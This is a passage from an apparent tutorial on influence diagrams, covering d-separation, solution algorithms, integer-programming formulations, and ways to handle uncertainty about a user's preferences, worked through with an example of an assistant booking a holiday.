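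The general test uses d-separation, a rule for reading independence from a graph. A path between two nodes is any sequence of arrows connecting them, whichever way the arrows point. Given a set Z of nodes whose values are known, a path is blocked if at least one of these conditions holds:

- It passes through a node in Z where the two arrows don't both point inwards.
- It passes through a node where both arrows point inwards, and neither that node nor any of its descendants is in Z.

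If a set of nodes Z blocks every path between two nodes, Z d-separates them, and once the values in Z are known, learning the value of one gives no information about the other.

The second condition can seem odd at first, because observing a common effect opens a path between its causes. In an example from Shachter, a woman visiting a friend starts to sneeze, which could mean a cold or an allergy to cats. The two explanations were unrelated before she sneezed, but now evidence for one makes the other less likely. When she notices scratches on the furniture, a cat becomes more likely and a cold less likely.

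An observation X is nonrequisite for a decision D if D and its other observations d-separate X from every utility node that D can affect:

X ⊥ U_D | (Pa(D) ∪ {D}) \ {X}

Here ⊥ means "is d-separated from", U_D is the set of those utility nodes, and Pa(D) is the set of D's parents. The newspaper passes this test because Forecast or Trip blocks every path from it to Alice's Utility. If the assistant couldn't see the original forecast, the path from the newspaper back through Forecast and Weather would be open, and the newspaper would be requisite.

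Shachter's Bayes-Ball algorithm finds the requisite observations in time proportional to the size of the graph. When a diagram has several decisions, the algorithm starts at the last one, deletes the information arcs that can't affect that decision, and then moves to the previous one.

Researchers had known since the late 1990s that the test is sound, meaning that any observation it rules out is worthless. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) give what they describe as the first correct proof that the test is also complete for diagrams with one decision. Completeness means that if the test does not rule out an observation, some choice of probabilities and utilities for the same graph makes that observation valuable, so no test based only on the graph could correctly rule out more.

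Completeness doesn't follow from the definition of d-separation, because an open path shows that the observation may carry information about utility, but that information may not help with the choice. If sun added 10 to the value of either trip, the forecast would help predict how much Alice will enjoy her holiday but not where to send her. Everitt and colleagues therefore had to construct, for every graph with an open path, a set of numbers under which the observation changes the best achievable utility. They base criteria about the incentives of AI systems on this result.

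The test can't show that an observation is worth having under the actual numbers. For example, the forecast with 75% accuracy is requisite but worth nothing.

### Longer plans

Dropping nonrequisite observations saves a lot of computation when there are many decisions. Suppose the assistant plans ten days of Alice's holiday. Each morning it sees whether she is rested, tired or exhausted, then picks one of two activities. Her energy the next morning depends on both. By the last morning the assistant has observed ten energy levels and made nine earlier choices, which gives about 30 million possible states of information. But her current energy d-separates the past from everything the last choice can affect, so the assistant only needs to work out one choice for each of the three energy levels.

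An additive utility function keeps the utility table from growing similarly fast. If each day contributes its own amount to the total, ten tables of six entries each can replace one table of about 60 million entries. Shachter's 1986 algorithm assumed a single utility node. In 1990, Tatman and Shachter extended the method to several utility nodes, which the program adds together only when it has to.

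The program first finds the best activity on day ten for each energy level. This gives three values, one each for waking up rested, tired or exhausted that morning. The program then adds the average of these values to the utility of each choice on day nine, solves that day, and continues back to day one. This method is called dynamic programming and is standard in operations research. When a diagram has separate utility nodes, a program can apply it without a specially written model.

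Jensen and colleagues then reorganised the calculation around a junction tree. The program groups the variables into overlapping clusters and links these into a tree, so that any variable in two clusters also appears in every cluster between them. For the holiday, the first cluster could contain Monday's energy, Monday's activity and Tuesday's energy, the second could contain Tuesday's energy, Tuesday's activity and Wednesday's energy, and so on. At each cluster, the program sums or maximizes over the variables not shared with the next cluster, then passes on a small table about the shared ones. A special procedure for building the clusters ensures that the sums and maxima come in a permitted order.

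The work needed to solve a diagram depends mainly on the size of the largest cluster. Researchers measure this by treewidth, which is one less than the number of variables in the largest cluster when the variables are grouped to keep that cluster as small as possible. The diagram for Alice's holiday has a treewidth of two whether the holiday lasts ten days or a hundred.

The saving disappears if the assistant can't see Alice's energy directly. Suppose it only hears "fine" or "not fine" each morning, and Alice sometimes says "fine" out of politeness. Her earlier answers help to interpret the latest one, so no observation is redundant. The last choice can depend on ten answers and nine earlier activities, which gives 524,288 possible states of information, and each additional day multiplies that number by four. Variable elimination would still find the best policy for a decision maker with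 perfect recall, but the policy may be too large to write down.

### Decision makers who forget

In 2001, Lauritzen and Nilsson proposed the limited-memory influence diagram as a way around this. It drops the no-forgetting rule, so a decision maker knows only what the drawn information arcs show. The assistant could then choose each day's activity using only that morning's answer.

Their best-known example is a pig farm, which *Decision Programming for Multi-Stage Optimization under Uncertainty* (Salo, Andelmin and Oliveira, 2019) also uses. A vet visits every month, tests each pig for a disease, and decides whether to inject a drug that both cures and prevents it. After four months the farmer sells the pigs, and healthy ones fetch more. Nobody keeps records for individual pigs, so the vet knows only a pig's age and its latest test result. There are three treatment decisions with four possible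 rules each, which makes 64 policies. A vet who remembered every test and injection would have 2^42 possible policies, or about 4.4 trillion.

Limited memory can make the problem harder to solve. With perfect recall, variable elimination can find the best action for each of the vet's 42 states of information separately, starting from the last visit. Without records, the best rule for the last visit depends on the rules for the earlier ones, because the vet doesn't know whether a pig that tests positive today had an injection last month.

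Lauritzen and Nilsson's method for such diagrams, single policy update, starts with any policy and finds the best rule for one decision at a time, holding the others fixed, until no single change helps. It can stop before finding the best policy. Suppose one program books Alice's flight and another books her hotel, and neither has access to the other's booking. Two Beach bookings have a utility of 76 for her, two City bookings have 50, and a mismatch has 0. If both programs start with City, changing either one alone lowers the utility from 50 to 0, so the method stops at 50 even though 76 is possible.

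*Integer programming on the junction tree polytope for influence diagrams* (Parmentier, Cohen and colleagues, 2019) describes a second graph, derived from the diagram, whose nodes are the decisions. An arrow between two decisions means that the best rule for one may depend on the rule chosen for the other. If this graph has no cycles, the diagram is "soluble" and single policy update always reaches the best policy. The flight and hotel decisions depend on each other, which makes a cycle. If the hotel program had access to the flight booking, its best rule would be to match that booking, however the flight program chooses, and the cycle would disappear.

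Parmentier and colleagues, citing work by Mauá and co-authors, report that finding the best policy for a diagram that is not soluble is NP-hard, even when the treewidth is at most two or the diagram is a tree of two-valued variables. No known method can solve every such problem in a time that grows only as a power of its size, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. Even finding an approximate solution is NP-hard. With perfect recall, by contrast, the difficulty comes from the size of the tables, and a diagram whose tables stay small is easy to solve.

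The distinction affects ordinary software users. *An efficient mixed-integer linear programming formulation for solving influence diagrams* (Terho, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) reports that the default algorithm in GeNIe, a widely available program, assumes perfect recall. The default in Hugin, another such program, improves one decision rule at a time and may miss the best policy in some limited-memory diagrams.

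### Integer programming

Most recent exact methods translate the diagram into a mixed-integer linear program, which maximizes a linear function under linear constraints, with some variables restricted to whole numbers. Commercial solvers, which have improved for decades, can then solve it.

In the version by Salo and colleagues, called Decision Programming, each possible choice in each state of information gets a variable z that is 1 if the policy makes that choice and 0 otherwise. Alice's problem has four, such as z(Beach | forecast of sun). Each complete scenario s, or path, gets a probability π(s). The solver then works on this problem:

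maximize Σₛ π(s) × U(s)

subject to 0 ≤ π(s) ≤ p(s), and π(s) ≤ z for every choice made on path s

U(s) is the utility of the path, which the analyst scales so that it is never negative, and p(s) is the product of the path's chance probabilities. The z variables for each state of information must also add up to 1. For the path with sun, a forecast of sun and Beach, p(s) is 0.63. If the policy is to book Beach after a forecast of sun, the solver can raise π(s) to 0.63; otherwise π(s) must be 0. These inequalities replace a product of several z variables, which would not be linear.

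This approach doesn't require perfect recall, and the analyst can add further conditions. Suppose Alice accepts at most a 2% chance of a rainy beach. Following the forecast gives a 3% chance, so the only policy left is to always book City, which has an expected utility of 50. Variable elimination can't handle this limit directly, because it chooses an action for each state of information separately, while the limit applies to all of them together.

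Such limits also make the test for nonrequisite observations unreliable, as Terho and colleagues warn. Suppose the assistant sees a coin toss before booking. The test rules the coin out because it has nothing to do with the weather. But if the assistant books Beach only when the forecast is sun and the coin lands heads, the chance of a rainy beach falls to 1.5% and the expected utility rises from 50 to 65.3. A program that deleted the coin to save time would miss this policy.

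Salo and colleagues tested their method on a structure under an uncertain load, where each of several sensors controls one reinforcement without sharing its readings. With nine sensors there are just over a million paths. The solver took an average of 1,727 seconds with added constraints based on the fact that probabilities sum to one, and found no solution within seven hours without them. They also extended the pig farm to seven treatment decisions, which took 617 seconds, about thirty times as long as with six. Both problems are small enough for a program to try every policy, since seven pig-farm decisions allow only 16,384 policies and nine sensors 262,144. The method's advantage is its flexibility, but it needs a variable for every path.

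Parmentier and colleagues avoid listing the paths by building their program on a type of junction tree, with variables for the probabilities within each cluster. They tested it on randomly generated problems with twenty decisions each, including a limited-memory version of the kind of problem where the assistant can't see Alice's energy. On ten problems of this kind with about 10⁴⁸ policies each, the best version of their program always found the optimum, taking about 71 seconds on average. With 10²⁰⁰ policies it reached the one-hour limit every time, but still guaranteed that its best policy was within about 4% of the optimum on average. Across the different sizes of this problem, the integer program improved on the result of single policy update by only about 1% to 4% on average, and in a second family of problems by less than 0.2%, so the guarantee may be more useful than the improvement.

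According to Terho and colleagues, Hankimaa and co-authors tightened Decision Programming in 2025, and Herrala, Terho and Oliveira adapted the junction-tree version to measures of risk in the same year. The 2026 method by Terho and colleagues merges all paths that look the same to the decision maker. This reduces Alice's eight paths to four, because the assistant never sees the weather before booking. The numbers attached to the four paths are 63.6, 33, 12.4 and 17, the same numbers that variable elimination produced in its first step.

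The saving grows with the number of unobserved quantities. Terho and colleagues tested the three formulations on a problem with nine uncertain quantities, in which an operator decides whether to inspect a turbine and then whether to maintain it. They allowed one hour and 16 gigabytes of memory per problem. With six possible values per quantity, Decision Programming needs about 90 million variables and the new method about 70,000. The new method solved all fifty random examples of that size, averaging 322 seconds with adjusted solver settings and 1,111 with the default ones. With default settings, the junction-tree version solved every example with three values per quantity but only ten of the fifty with four, and Decision Programming solved none with more than two.

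The new method did even better on a lake-management problem where the aim was to maximize the average utility of the worst 20% of outcomes. With ten values per quantity, it took about two seconds, while the other two formulations found no solution within the hour.

The limits are still easy to reach. In a version of the oil prospector's problem where she chooses all her geological tests at once, the new method handled seven tests and ran out of memory at eight, while the older formulations handled six. When she could wait for one result before ordering the next test, the junction-tree version was faster. Terho and colleagues conclude that no formulation is best for every problem, and they don't yet have a rule for choosing one in advance.

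## Treating the user's utility as an uncertain quantity

To solve Alice's diagram, the assistant needed to know that she was an outdoor type. If it doesn't know her type, it can treat it as an uncertain quantity with a probability distribution, just like the weather.

Jimison and co-authors (1992), working on models of chronic disease, allowed for uncertainty about how a particular patient values the outcomes. Poh and Horvitz (1993) studied the value of refining a decision model before acting on it. Chajewska and Koller (2000) proposed treating a person's utility for each outcome as a random variable and estimating its distribution from other people's answers. They pointed out that traditional decision theory requires each new user's whole utility function and makes no use of experience with earlier users.

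### A node for the preference type

Alice's diagram needs one more oval, labelled θ (theta), for her preference type. It has two values, O for outdoor and C for culture, and each determines her utility function. An arrow runs from θ to Alice's Utility, which now has Trip, Weather and θ as parents, so its table lists utilities for both types. No arrow runs from θ to Trip, because the assistant books the trip without knowing her type. The diagram describes what the assistant knows, so θ is uncertain even if Alice knows her own type.

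Suppose that six in ten of the assistant's similar clients have been outdoor types, so it gives O a probability of 0.6. The expected utilities are then:

Beach: 0.6 × 76 + 0.4 × 28 = 56.8

City: 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 80 = 62

The assistant should book City even though Alice is probably an outdoor type. The wrong trip lowers her utility by 26 points if she is an outdoor type and by 52 if she is a culture type, so Beach is better only when the probability that she is an outdoor type is above two thirds.

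Real applications need more than two types. The prenatal-testing diagram of Chajewska and colleagues has a node called Utility Function, whose value is a list of one woman's utilities for all the outcomes. Each utility can be any number between 0 and 1, so the distribution is continuous and the sums over θ become integrals.

### Averaging the utilities first

If θ is never observed and is independent of the outcomes, the assistant doesn't need the extra node. It can average the two utility functions and solve the original diagram. To see why, let x stand for a complete scenario, including the choices that a policy δ makes in it. The expected utility of δ is:

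EU(δ) = Σ(θ) P(θ) Σ(x) P(x | δ) u(x, θ)

Since P(x | δ) does not depend on θ, the two sums can change places:

EU(δ) = Σ(x) P(x | δ) ū(x), where ū(x) = Σ(θ) P(θ) u(x, θ)

The function ū gives the mean utility of each scenario. For Alice, a sunny beach has a mean utility of 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 40 = 76, a rainy beach has 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 0 = 12, and City has 62. The expected utility of Beach is therefore 0.7 × 76 + 0.3 × 12 = 56.8, the same as before.

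Chajewska and colleagues describe this result as well known. Because of it, uncertainty about utilities adds little computation: once a program has the mean utilities, solving for a thousand types takes no longer than solving for one. The result also implies that only the means affect the booking. An assistant that is certain City is worth 62 to Alice will book the same trip as one that is unsure whether it is worth 50 or 80 but whose mean estimate is 62, although the second has more to gain from asking her.

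The result still holds when the assistant makes an observation before booking, as long as the observation is irrelevant to the type, like the weather forecast with 90% accuracy. Using the mean utilities, the assistant should book Beach after a forecast of sun and City after a forecast of rain. This has an expected utility of 69.3, so the forecast is worth 69.3 − 62 = 7.3. If the assistant knew Alice's type, the same forecast would be worth 4.6 for the outdoor type and nothing for the culture type, who should go to the city in any weather. The forecast is worth more here when her type is unknown, because the expected utilities of the two trips are closer and the forecast is more likely to change the booking.

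### When the average misleads

Averaging in advance can go wrong when the assistant observes something related to θ before a choice. Suppose it can look up where Alice went on her last holiday, and that 80% of outdoor types last went to a beach, compared with 30% of culture types. By Bayes' rule, the probability of O is 0.8 if she went to a beach and 0.3 if she went to a city.

| Last holiday | Probability | Expected utility of Beach | Expected utility of City |
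|---|---|---|---|
| Beach | 0.6 | 66.4 | 56 |
| City | 0.4 | 42.4 | 71 |

The best policy is to book the same kind of trip as last time, which has an expected utility of 0.6 × 66.4 + 0.4 × 71 = 68.2. A program that averaged the utilities first would always book City, for an expected utility of 62. Averaging would also remove θ, the only link between the last holiday and Alice's utility, so the d-separation test would discard the last holiday, the most useful observation in the diagram.

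When a plan involves several decisions, the averages can also change partway through. If Alice comes back delighted from a museum on Monday, the assistant should use different averages on Tuesday. It can either keep θ in the diagram or recalculate the averages for each state of information.

The result also fails if θ is correlated with the outcomes, even if the assistant observes nothing. Suppose Alice has chosen her week but hasn't yet told the assistant which. An outdoor type would choose only a week when sun is certain, while a culture type would choose one with a 25% chance of sun. The overall probability of sun is still 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.7, so the mean-utility calculation still ranks City first. But Beach's true expected utility is 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × (0.25 × 40) = 64, which is higher than City's 62, because the beach is certain to be sunny if Alice is an outdoor type.

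In the diagram, this correlation needs an arrow between θ and Weather. The assistant could still use averages, but it would have to weight the types separately for each kind of weather. For example, rain would now imply that Alice is a culture type, so a city trip in the rain would be worth 80 on average.

Chajewska and Koller mention a real correlation of this kind. Earlier research found that people who have experienced an outcome tend to give it a higher utility than people who only imagine it. A patient's medical history may therefore be relevant to both her risks and her preferences. Chajewska and Koller suggest adding such links to the model as dependencies. A decision that changes θ would also break the independence.

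### Learning the distribution from other people

The probability of 0.6 came from the assistant's earlier clients. Chajewska and Koller developed a way to learn such a distribution from a database of interviews. Their method takes the number of types as given, but it infers which type each person probably belongs to and how each type's utility function splits into smaller functions.

They assume that each person's answers arise in four steps:

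1. The person belongs to one of a few clusters, each with its own probability.
2. The parameters of her utility function come from a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve in several dimensions) that is specific to her cluster.
3. Those parameters determine her utility for every outcome.
4. Her answers in the interview equal those utilities plus random errors.

The result is a mixture of Gaussians, with one bell curve per cluster. To fit it, an algorithm estimates how likely each person is to belong to each cluster, updates the clusters using those estimates, and repeats until the values barely change. An outer search tries different ways of splitting the utility functions and scores each by how well it explains the data.

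Chajewska and Koller applied this to interviews from a prenatal diagnosis centre in San Francisco. The interviewers had recruited 70 women at a counselling session, before the women had decided whether to have a test or which one. Chajewska and Koller used the 51 women who completed the interview, which covered 22 outcomes. Each woman had rated the outcomes with the standard gamble and with a visual analog scale, which involves marking how good an outcome is on a line between two extremes. Because such methods often give different results, Chajewska and Koller analysed the two sets of answers as separate databases.

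Chajewska and Koller tried models with one, two and three clusters. A three-cluster model scored best in both databases, and models with several clusters scored much better than models with one. Models that split the utility function differently in different clusters also scored better than models that used the same split throughout. They took this as support for their hypothesis that the population contains distinct groups whose preferences differ in structure as well as in strength.

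The sample is too small to establish that. With three clusters, each has an average of only 17 women. Three was also the largest number tried, so four might have scored even better. Chajewska and Koller say that the database is too small for the models to represent the true structure of the population's utilities.

In their tests on artificial data with two clusters and 10 to 100 simulated people, the algorithm always found one cluster with a completely additive utility function and one with no structure, whatever the true structure was. It needed 1,000 to 5,000 people to get the structure right or nearly right. The simulated problem had only 12 outcomes, and the real sample of 51 people falls within the range where the algorithm failed. The finding that different clusters have different structures could therefore be a product of the method.

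A distribution can still be useful when its clusters are uncertain, because it helps to correct errors in a new user's answers. The corrected estimate is a compromise between what the person said and what is typical of her cluster, weighted by how reliable each is. In the simplest case, with one utility, it is:

estimate = (answer / σ² + μ / τ²) / (1 / σ² + 1 / τ²)

Here μ is the cluster's mean, τ² measures how much people in the cluster differ, and σ² measures the error in the answers. Suppose the assistant knows Alice is an outdoor type and she says City is worth 90 to her. If the average for outdoor types is 50 and the two variances are equal, the estimate is 70. This changes the booking, since City beats Beach at 90 but loses to it at 70.

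In simulations, Chajewska and Koller found that these corrected estimates were closer to the truth than uncorrected ones, but they had given the algorithm the correct structure, which favoured it. The correction also disadvantages people with unusual preferences, because it can't distinguish an honest but rare answer from a mistake. Chajewska and Koller suggest using the model to detect such people and ask them more questions. The assistant should at least check Alice's answer of 90 before overriding it.

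### Comparing one type with another

Even with a perfect database, the assistant would have to decide how a point on the outdoor scale compares with a point on the culture scale. If the assistant halves every number for the culture type, culture Alice would still make exactly the same choices, but the expected utilities become:

Beach: 0.6 × 76 + 0.4 × 14 = 51.2

City: 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 40 = 46

The assistant now books Beach, although nothing has changed about Alice, the weather or the probability of each type.

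In *On the Foundations of Expected Expected Utility*, Boutilier (2003) analyses decisions based on "expected expected utility", which averages utility over outcomes and then over utility functions. He warns that these decisions are sensitive to exactly how the analyst represents each utility function, and he uses the axioms of decision theory to examine when the double average gives sensible decisions.

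For Alice's trip, City remains the better booking as long as the culture type's utilities are multiplied by more than 0.75. Adding a constant to all of one type's utilities doesn't change the booking, because it changes the expected utility of both trips equally, provided that the booking can't change her type. Rescaling a type's utilities affects the booking in the same way as changing that type's probability, so halving the culture type's utilities has the same effect as raising the probability of O from 0.6 to 0.75. Someone who saw only the assistant's bookings couldn't tell whether it gave culture types a low probability or gave their preferences less weight.

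Asking Alice more questions about gambles doesn't solve the problem. If she is an outdoor type, her answers reveal her utility function as an outdoor type, up to a choice of zero and unit, but not how much the same trips would matter to her if she were a culture type. Economists face the same difficulty when comparing one person's gains with another's losses.

### Ways of fixing the scale

The usual solution is to normalize the utility functions, which means rescaling them all by the same rule. *Utility Elicitation as a Classification Problem* (2013) describes the most common rule, which gives the best possible outcome a utility of 1 and the worst 0. Alice's utility functions both span 80 points, from 20 to 100 and from 0 to 80, so this rule leaves their relative scale unchanged. Beach gets 0.56 and City gets 0.625.

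However, the result depends on which outcomes are on the list. Suppose a travel agent adds a rafting trip, which is worth 60 to the outdoor type and −80 to the culture type. The culture scale now has to cover 160 points instead of 80, so every other difference on it counts for half as much. Beach now scores 0.69, City still scores 0.625, and rafting scores only 0.3. Adding the rafting trip therefore makes the assistant switch from City to Beach, even though it would never book the rafting trip itself.

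Very unlikely outcomes cause the same trouble. *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a post about combining utility functions, argues that they shouldn't have much effect on the normalization. Weighting each outcome by its probability would reduce their influence, but the probabilities depend on the decision maker's actions, which the analyst doesn't yet know.

Another approach scales each utility function by what is at stake in the decision. *Best utility normalisation method to date?* considers dividing each function by the difference between its expected values under two policies. If these are the best and worst trips for each type, the analyst divides by 26 for the outdoor type and by 52 for the culture type. Each type's best and worst trips then differ by exactly one unit, so with only two trips, the one that the more probable type prefers always has the higher expected utility.

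| Normalization | Beach | City | Booking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best outcome 1, worst outcome 0 | 0.56 | 0.625 | City |
| The same rule, with rafting on the list | 0.69 | 0.625 | Beach |
| Best trip 1, worst trip 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | Beach |

The last rule treats the types equally, but it erases any real difference in how much they care. If the wrong trip would be a mild disappointment for outdoor Alice and a ruined holiday for culture Alice, the assistant should take this into account.

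An analyst could also choose two outcomes and assume that the difference between them matters equally to everyone. Chajewska and colleagues do this with a universal best outcome and a universal worst one. For Alice, the analyst could use money instead. Suppose a saving of €100 is worth 10 points on the outdoor scale and 20 on the culture scale. To make money count equally, the analyst would halve the culture numbers, and the assistant would then book Beach. This is reasonable if both types care equally about money, but the culture type might care less about her holiday than about her savings, or might be short of money.

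*Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) uses utility functions that are weighted sums of several attributes. Because the algorithms it combines require different scales, it allows either the weights or their squares to add up to 1. Both scalings rank outcomes identically for any one person, but the choice between them can matter when utility functions are averaged.

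The two ways of scaling the weights can rank options differently for a mixture of people, though. Suppose there are two equally likely types of people, one who cares equally about two attributes and one who cares only about the first. If each type's weights must add up to 1, they are (0.5, 0.5) and (1, 0), which average to (0.75, 0.25). If the squares of the weights must add up to 1, the weights are about (0.71, 0.71) and (1, 0), which average to about (0.85, 0.35). An option that scores 1 on the first attribute and 0 on the second beats an option that scores 0.6 and 1 under the first rule, by 0.75 to 0.70, but loses under the second, by about 0.85 to 0.87.

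Expected utility theory gives no reason to prefer any of these rules over the others. Choosing between them is a value judgment, like deciding how many dollars a case of cancer counts for in Howard and Matheson's chemical example. The analyst should state that judgment and report how far the scale could move before the recommendation changes. For Alice, reducing the culture scale by a quarter is enough to change it.

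### Doing without a prior

The assistant may also have no basis for the probability of 0.6. In *GAI Networks for Utility Elicitation*, Gonzales and Perny (2005) object that a prior distribution over utilities is often unavailable. For example, a company manager facing a decision is unlikely to have a distribution of other managers' utilities. Gonzales and Perny prefer to use the structure of the person's own utility function and ask simple questions until they have determined the whole function.

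The objection is strongest for unusual decisions. Hospitals see many patients with similar choices, and some have collected those patients' utilities. For other decisions a rough guess may be enough, because the assistant only needs to know whether the probability of O is above or below two thirds. But when the guess is close to two thirds, as 0.6 is, a careless prior could easily lead to the wrong booking.

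Without a prior, the assistant can work with the set of utility functions that Alice might have. One option dominates another if it is at least as good under every function in the set and better under at least one. The assistant can discard the dominated option. Suppose the assistant knows that Alice is an outdoor type but knows only that City is worth between 30 and 70 to her. Beach has an expected utility of 76, so it dominates City and the assistant does not need to ask further questions. If City could be worth up to 90, neither trip would dominate.

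In *A Hybrid Approach to Reasoning with Partially Elicited Preference Models*, Ha and Haddawy (2013) use a person's comparisons to narrow the set of possible utility functions. They note that most people can say which of two films they preferred, but few could say how much they care about the costume designer. They assume a utility function that can depend on every combination of attributes, which requires 2ⁿ − 1 coefficients for n attributes, or 31 for five. Each comparison gives a linear inequality that the coefficients must satisfy. A program can then check whether the inequalities imply that one option is at least as good as another, without finding the coefficients. If the comparisons contradict each other, no coefficients fit, and Ha and Haddawy leave open how to identify the faulty comparisons.

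Dominance doesn't require comparable scales, since it compares two options under one utility function at a time. But it often leaves several options undominated. For example, if Alice could be either type in the original table, neither trip dominates the other.

### Keeping every undominated policy

Wilson and Marinescu (2012), in *An Axiomatic Framework for Influence Diagram Computation with Partially Ordered Utilities*, extend this approach to whole influence diagrams. An analyst may be unable to put different consequences, such as money and health, on one scale without arbitrary choices, so they allow utilities that are only partially ordered. This means that there can be two values where neither is at least as good as the other. A utility can be a list of numbers, one per objective, or a lower and an upper bound. One pair of bounds is at least as good as another if both its lower and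 upper bounds are at least as high.

Their algorithm is a form of variable elimination. It sums over chance nodes as usual, but at a decision node it keeps all the undominated values instead of a single maximum. Wilson and Marinescu list the conditions under which this works. For example, adding the same amount to two utilities, or multiplying both by the same probability, must not reverse their order.

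For Alice, each utility can be a pair of numbers, one for each type. With the forecast, summing out the weather gives:

| Forecast | Beach (O, C) | City (O, C) |
|---|---|---|
| Sun | (63.6, 25.2) | (33, 52.8) |
| Rain | (12.4, 2.8) | (17, 27.2) |

After a forecast of rain, City is better for both types, so the program discards Beach. After a forecast of sun, each trip is better for one type, so it keeps both. Adding the rows leaves two policies: following the forecast, worth (80.6, 52.4), and always booking City, worth (50, 80). The program eliminated the other two without using a probability for Alice's type or comparing the two scales.

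A person can then choose between the remaining policies or provide a little more information. Compared with always booking City, following the forecast gains 30.6 for the outdoor type and loses 27.6 for the culture type. If Alice's friends agree only that, after accounting for probability and scale, the outdoor numbers should count at least as much as the culture numbers, the assistant should follow the forecast. Wilson and Marinescu allow for such imprecise trade-offs, which reduce the number of undominated values.

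Marinescu, Razak and Wilson (2012) develop the same approach for diagrams with several objectives. Its weakness is that the number of undominated policies can grow very quickly. If a plan has twenty separate choices with two undominated options each, there may be about a million combinations to keep.

### Minimax regret

An assistant that has to book now can choose among the remaining options by minimax regret, a rule that limits how much Alice could lose through the assistant's ignorance of her preferences. *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities* (Braziunas and Boutilier, 2012) recommends the rule when information about the distribution of utility functions is not easily available. The paper defines it for choices between outcomes that are certain, such as products in a database. The version for uncertain outcomes replaces utilities with expected utilities and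 has three steps. Let U be the set of possible utility functions, and let EU(d; u) be the expected utility of decision d under the function u.

1. The pairwise regret of choosing d instead of d′ is the most that the person could lose by it: R(d, d′) = max(u in U) [EU(d′; u) − EU(d; u)].
2. The maximum regret of d is its largest pairwise regret: MR(d) = max(d′) R(d, d′).
3. The recommended decision is the one with the smallest maximum regret.

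Without the forecast, the calculation for Alice is:

| Booking | Regret if O | Regret if C | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beach | 0 | 52 | 52 |
| City | 26 | 0 | 26 |

The assistant should book City, which guarantees that Alice loses at most 26 points compared with the best trip for her type.

The guarantee is useful when the assistant knows nothing about the probabilities. If it knows something, minimax regret can waste that knowledge. The rule would still recommend City if 99% of similar clients were outdoor types, although Beach would then be better by about 25 points on average. Adding an option that isn't chosen can also change the recommendation. If a trekking trip were available with an expected utility of 110 for the outdoor type and 0 for the culture type, City's maximum regret would rise to 60, Beach's would stay at 52, and trekking's would be 80, so the assistant would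 book Beach instead of City.

Minimax regret also brings back the problem of comparing types, because it compares a loss to outdoor Alice with a loss to culture Alice. If the assistant halves the culture numbers, the two trips tie with a maximum regret of 26. If it reduces them further, the rule selects Beach. Minimax regret lets the assistant avoid choosing a probability for each type, but the assistant still has to decide how much each type's losses count.

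## Learning preferences from answers and behaviour

If the assistant doesn't know whether Alice is an outdoor or a culture type, it can ask her or look at her past choices. An analyst can add both kinds of evidence to the diagram like any other observation.

### What a question is worth

To add a question, the analyst draws a decision node labelled Ask and a chance node labelled Answer. Answer has arrows from Ask and from θ, Alice's preference type, because both affect what she says. Information arcs run from both new nodes to Trip. If the assistant doesn't ask, Answer takes the dummy value "none". If a question takes Alice's time or tries her patience, the analyst adds a separate utility node for that burden.

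If the assistant doesn't ask, it books City, which has an expected utility of 62. If it asks and Alice's answer always reveals her type, it books the better trip for that type, and the expected utility is 0.6 × 76 + 0.4 × 80 = 77.6. Asking therefore raises the expected utility by 15.6.

Alice may not know herself that well. Suppose that her answer is right 80% of the time, whichever type she is:

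| Alice's answer | Probability of the answer | Probability of O afterwards | Expected utility of Beach | Expected utility of City |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Outdoor" | 0.56 | 0.857 | 69.1 | 54.3 |
| "Culture" | 0.44 | 0.273 | 41.1 | 71.8 |

The assistant should follow the answer, which gives an expected utility of 0.56 × 69.1 + 0.44 × 71.8 = 70.32, so this question is worth 8.32. An error rate of one in five removes nearly half the question's value. Following an answer that is right with probability q gains 36.4q − 20.8 over booking City. This gain is negative when q is below about 0.57, so the assistant should then book City whatever she says.

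The assistant can compare a question about Alice with a question about the world because the values of both are in the same units. Learning her type is worth 15.6, and the weather forecast is worth about 7.3 when her type is unknown. Learning both raises the expected utility to 0.6 × 80.6 + 0.4 × 80 = 80.36, a gain of 18.36. This is less than the sum of the separate values, 22.9, because the forecast is useless for a culture type and less useful for a known outdoor type than when her type is unknown.

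These values also depend on how the analyst scales one type's utilities against the other's. If the analyst halves the culture numbers, learning θ is worth 10.4 instead of 15.6.

### Choosing the next question

Real utility functions have many unknown numbers, so the assistant has to decide which question to ask and when to stop. The adaptive method of Chajewska and colleagues starts from a probability distribution over utility functions, which they learn from earlier patients, and repeats four steps:

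1. Solve the influence diagram with the mean utilities to find the best policy under the current distribution.
2. Estimate the expected loss from stopping now. If it is below a chosen threshold, recommend the policy and stop.
3. Otherwise, ask the question with the highest value of information.
4. Update the distribution with the answer and return to step 1.

For step 2, the program draws many utility functions from the current distribution. For each one, it solves the diagram and calculates how much worse the recommended policy is than the best policy for that utility function. The average of these differences is the expected loss. With only two types, the program doesn't need to sample. If the assistant books City, the loss is 26 if Alice is an outdoor type and 0 if she is a culture type, so the expected loss is 0.6 × 26 = 15.6. This equals the value of learning θ with certainty, since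 both measure what the assistant loses by not knowing her type. After one answer with 80% accuracy, the expected loss is 7.4 if she said "outdoor" and 7.1 if she said "culture".

Each question in step 3 is a single round of a standard gamble. The program picks one probability s, and the answer shows whether the outcome's utility is above or below s on a scale from 0 to 1. The program can then move to another outcome instead of continuing until the user is indifferent.

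Since s can be any number between 0 and 1, there are infinitely many possible questions. Chajewska and colleagues prove that the program only has to consider values of s at which two policies tie. Suppose that the assistant knows Alice is an outdoor type, but City could be worth anything from 40 to 100 to her, with every value equally likely. Beach has an expected utility of 76, so the two trips tie when City is worth 76. The value of asking whether City is worth more than some number depends on that number:

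- At 76, there is a 40% chance that she says yes. City is then worth 88 on average, a gain of 12 over Beach, so the question is worth 4.8.
- At 70, there is a 50% chance that she says yes. City is then worth 85 on average, so the question is worth 4.5.
- At 50, City is worth only 75 on average if she says yes, so the assistant books Beach either way and the question is worth nothing.

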